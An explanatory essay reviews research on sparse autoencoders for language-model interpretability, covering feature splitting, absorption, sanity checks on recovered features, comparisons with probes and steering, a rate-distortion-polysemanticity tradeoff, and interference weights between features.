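Researchers choose how many features an autoencoder learns, and the choice affects which ones they find. The Anthropic autoencoder had one feature for base64 when it learned 512 features and three when it learned 4,096. One of the three fired mainly on letters and another on digits. The third puzzled the team until they noticed that it fired more on base64 that encodes ordinary text. This example shows that an unsupervised method can reveal distinctions no one had thought to look for.

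Bricken and colleagues suggest that a model's true features come in clusters, which a small autoencoder summarises and a larger one splits into their members. If so, researchers may not need to get the number of features exactly right. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) agree that this splitting isn't necessarily a problem. They found separate features for tokens that start with capital "L" and lowercase "l", and either these or a single combined feature could be useful.

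One autoencoder learned more than 100 features for the word "the" in different contexts, and these are harder to interpret. The model might represent "the" and "physics" separately, and the autoencoder might combine them because its training penalizes one active unit less than two. Or the model might itself have a feature for "the" in physics text, which would let it predict the next noun more precisely. Bricken and colleagues expect the second explanation to be at least partly true, but acknowledge that the penalty may push autoencoders too far toward combined features.

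### When one feature absorbs another

The same saving can make a feature unreliable. Suppose the word "short" activates two orthogonal features of strength 1, one for words that start with S and one for the word itself. Two units, one for each feature, would have a total activation of 2. A single unit that points halfway between the two features reconstructs the input just as well with an activation of only √2, or about 1.41. An autoencoder can therefore lower its loss by making the "short" unit also represent the initial S and silencing the "starts with S" unit whenever the word is "short".

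Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. They reproduced it in a toy model with four features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they were independent, but when one feature occurred only alongside a more common one, the unit for the common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present.

The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One learned feature fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. The "short" feature points slightly in the direction that represents an initial S, and it fires about five times as strongly, which makes up for the small overlap. Ablating the "short" feature hurt the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the S component from the feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

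Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. No learned feature identified first letters as well as an ordinary linear probe. The "starts with S" feature would look clear to someone who read only the text on which it fires, but it can fail to fire on words that start with S. Huang and colleagues found the same kind of gap in GPT-2's neurons, so replacing neurons with learned features does not solve this problem. It also does not stop units from blending different meanings of the same word.

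Absorption leaves a mismatch between the direction a unit detects and the direction it writes. Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers could use such mismatches to find out which of a model's features are special cases of others.

### Accurate reconstructions of the wrong features

An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

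When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

This test is demanding because the data may be close to the limit of what is recoverable. For 20 active features out of 3,200, k·log(n/k) is about 100, the same as the number of dimensions. A real model has far more dimensions, although we don't know how many of its features are active at once. On the other hand, researchers can't give a real autoencoder the correct sparsity. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another synthetic experiment, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of the features when it kept 20 activations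 and 23.4% when it kept 50.

Researchers can't directly check the features found in a real model, so they rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested those scores on Gemma 2 2B by training autoencoders with some parts held at or near random values. These autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
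| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Some of these baselines can still learn a lot. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction can meet that condition and also reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was orthogonal to the starting point. The result shows that high scores are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features, but because the baselines can learn this much, it doesn't show that trained features are random.

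The part of the activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct can also confuse experiments. If a researcher changes one feature and gives the model the edited reconstruction, the unreconstructed part disappears as well, and the measured effect combines both changes. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a way to avoid this, which adds only the change to the original activation vector h:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

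Here z and z′ hold the feature strengths before and after the edit, and D is the matrix of feature directions. This isolates the effect of the edit, but the part that the features don't reconstruct stays in the model unexplained.

### Do learned features beat simpler methods?

If learned features match the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks, especially when labelled data is scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and compared a toolkit of five standard methods with one that also included probes that used learned features. For each task, they chose the method in each toolkit that did best on validation data and measured its performance on new examples.

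With plenty of data, the larger toolkit used learned features for 14 of the 113 tasks and performed slightly worse on average. Learned features didn't help on average when there were few examples or when one answer was much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons, a standard probe did better when some labels were wrong, and usually did better when the test text differed from the training text. Simpler methods also provided some of the benefits that had seemed specific to learned features, such as spotting mislabelled data.

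Lamsiyah and colleagues report a similar result in one comparison of steering methods. The task was to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language while staying relevant. A direction calculated from the difference between average activations scored 84.5, and the equivalent method with learned features scored 42.3. The two methods worked at different layers, so the features may not explain the whole gap. Kantamneni and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which neurons separated geographic information better than learned features did.

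Supporters of learned features can reply that a probe finds only what a researcher already thought to label. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a reusable set of features can still help people explore a model without a prediction task in mind, as the base64 example illustrates. Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out other uses. They cite work in which circuits of learned features helped to find and remove bias in a classifier. They also cite a study in which, when labelled data was scarce, ablating features worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns).

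A probe trains directly on the labels, so it isn't surprising that it predicts them better than features learned without labels. Learned features also fail to help when data is scarce, which is a bigger problem because that is when already having the right concepts should matter most.

### A proof that clean features can cost more

Splitting and absorption might be flaws that a better training method could fix. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, from May 2026, argues that the problem is more basic. It compares autoencoders on three quantities:

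- rate, the average number of active units
- distortion, the average squared reconstruction error
- polysemanticity, which is 0 if every unit points along one true concept and ½ if every unit points halfway between two orthogonal ones.

The paper proves that limiting polysemanticity can never reduce the lowest possible rate for a given distortion, or the lowest possible distortion for a given rate. This is almost true by definition, since adding a requirement can't improve the best solution. The paper's toy model is more informative because it shows when limiting polysemanticity strictly increases the minimum rate or distortion.

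Suppose there are three concepts but only two units, and the most common concept gets one of them. The other two concepts, fur and ears, each appear in 5% of photographs and appear together in 3%.

| Use of the second unit | When it makes an error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Fur only | Ears are present (5%) | 0.05 |
| Fur and ears merged | Exactly one of them is present (2% + 2%) | 0.04 |

The merged unit is better because fur and ears appear together more often than fur appears without ears. Merging can also help when there are enough units for each concept to have its own. In the toy model, an active single-concept unit reduces the error by one, but a merged unit reduces it by two when both of its concepts are present.

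This weakens the argument that squared error keeps learned features monosemantic, since that argument applied to features that never occur together, and these do. An autoencoder can therefore be polysemantic because it does its task well, and training it better won't remove the polysemanticity.

The exact results assume that every unit is a simple sum of concepts and that the concepts are orthogonal, which leaves out the superposition that autoencoders are supposed to undo. The same trade-off appeared in an experiment with 20 concepts in six dimensions, where the directions had to overlap. But the theory gives no estimate of how large the trade-off would be in a language model. If it is small, researchers could get cleaner features by accepting slightly less accurate reconstructions or a few more active features.

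*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* also uses the theory to check nine standard measures of autoencoder quality. If a measure tracks polysemanticity, it should indicate cleaner features as the limits on rate and distortion loosen. For TopK autoencoders on a Gemma model, the automated interpretability score moved in the opposite direction in 89% of comparisons. This is a reason to distrust the score but doesn't prove it wrong, because the theory describes the cleanest possible autoencoder within each pair of limits, and these autoencoders weren't trained to be as clean as possible.

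### Unwanted weights between features

Even perfect features would not make a network's weights readable. The direct weight between two features is the dot product of the vector that one writes to the residual stream and the vector that the other reads from it. But the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so these vectors overlap, and two unrelated features can therefore have a large weight between them. Such a weight is called an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

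In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic studied interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder that had 4,096 features and calculated the roughly 331 million direct weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. For each weight, they estimated how much it changed the model's predictions. For a sample of the weights, they also measured whether removing each one raised or lowered the loss.

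For example, the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model normally outweigh it, so it has little effect. This weight connects two tokens without passing through any learned feature, so a faulty decomposition can't be the cause.

Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, but 47.6% of the sampled weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take about 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping 99% would take 13.6%. Features therefore did not reduce the network to a short list of connections, and neither did neurons in Llama, where a faithful circuit needed about 100,000.

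Turner and colleagues still consider weights between features generally easier to interpret than weights between neurons. For example, the largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text favour Chinese punctuation and the first parts of Chinese characters, and these weights improve predictions. Some of the transcoder's features were themselves polysemantic, which is partly why the team suspects that a better decomposition would need fewer connections.

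### A description of the network or its actual parts?

Learned features can be a good description of a network even if the network isn't made of them. A good description is readable, predicts what the network does and leaves out as little as possible. In the one-layer model, features were much more readable than neurons and recovered most of the layer's effect. Splitting is compatible with this view, since a description can be useful at more than one level of detail. Absorption and reconstruction error make the description less accurate, by an amount researchers can measure.

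The claim that networks are made of features is much stronger, because it implies that a network has a definite set of features and that a good enough method would find them. Bricken and colleagues take no position on this claim, though they see similar features in separately trained models as evidence for it. But their two models learned from the same text, and the autoencoders had the same design, so some of the agreement may come from the data or the method. They also acknowledge that there may be no correct number of features, for example if some features form continuous families instead of separate directions.

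Even when editing a direction changes a model's behaviour, that direction may not be part of how the model normally produces the behaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a direction with two components. One tracked a concept but had no effect on the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. Editing along this direction transferred information from one component to the other and changed the model's answer, although the unedited model never used that route.

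The original counting argument depends on the stronger claim, because it assumes that the network has a definite set of features that outnumber its neurons. Someone who only wants a good description can't use that argument to reject neurons in advance, but can compare neurons with learned features on how much they explain and how easy they are to understand. A neuron also has one advantage over any learned feature, which is that the network certainly computes with it, however mixed its meaning.
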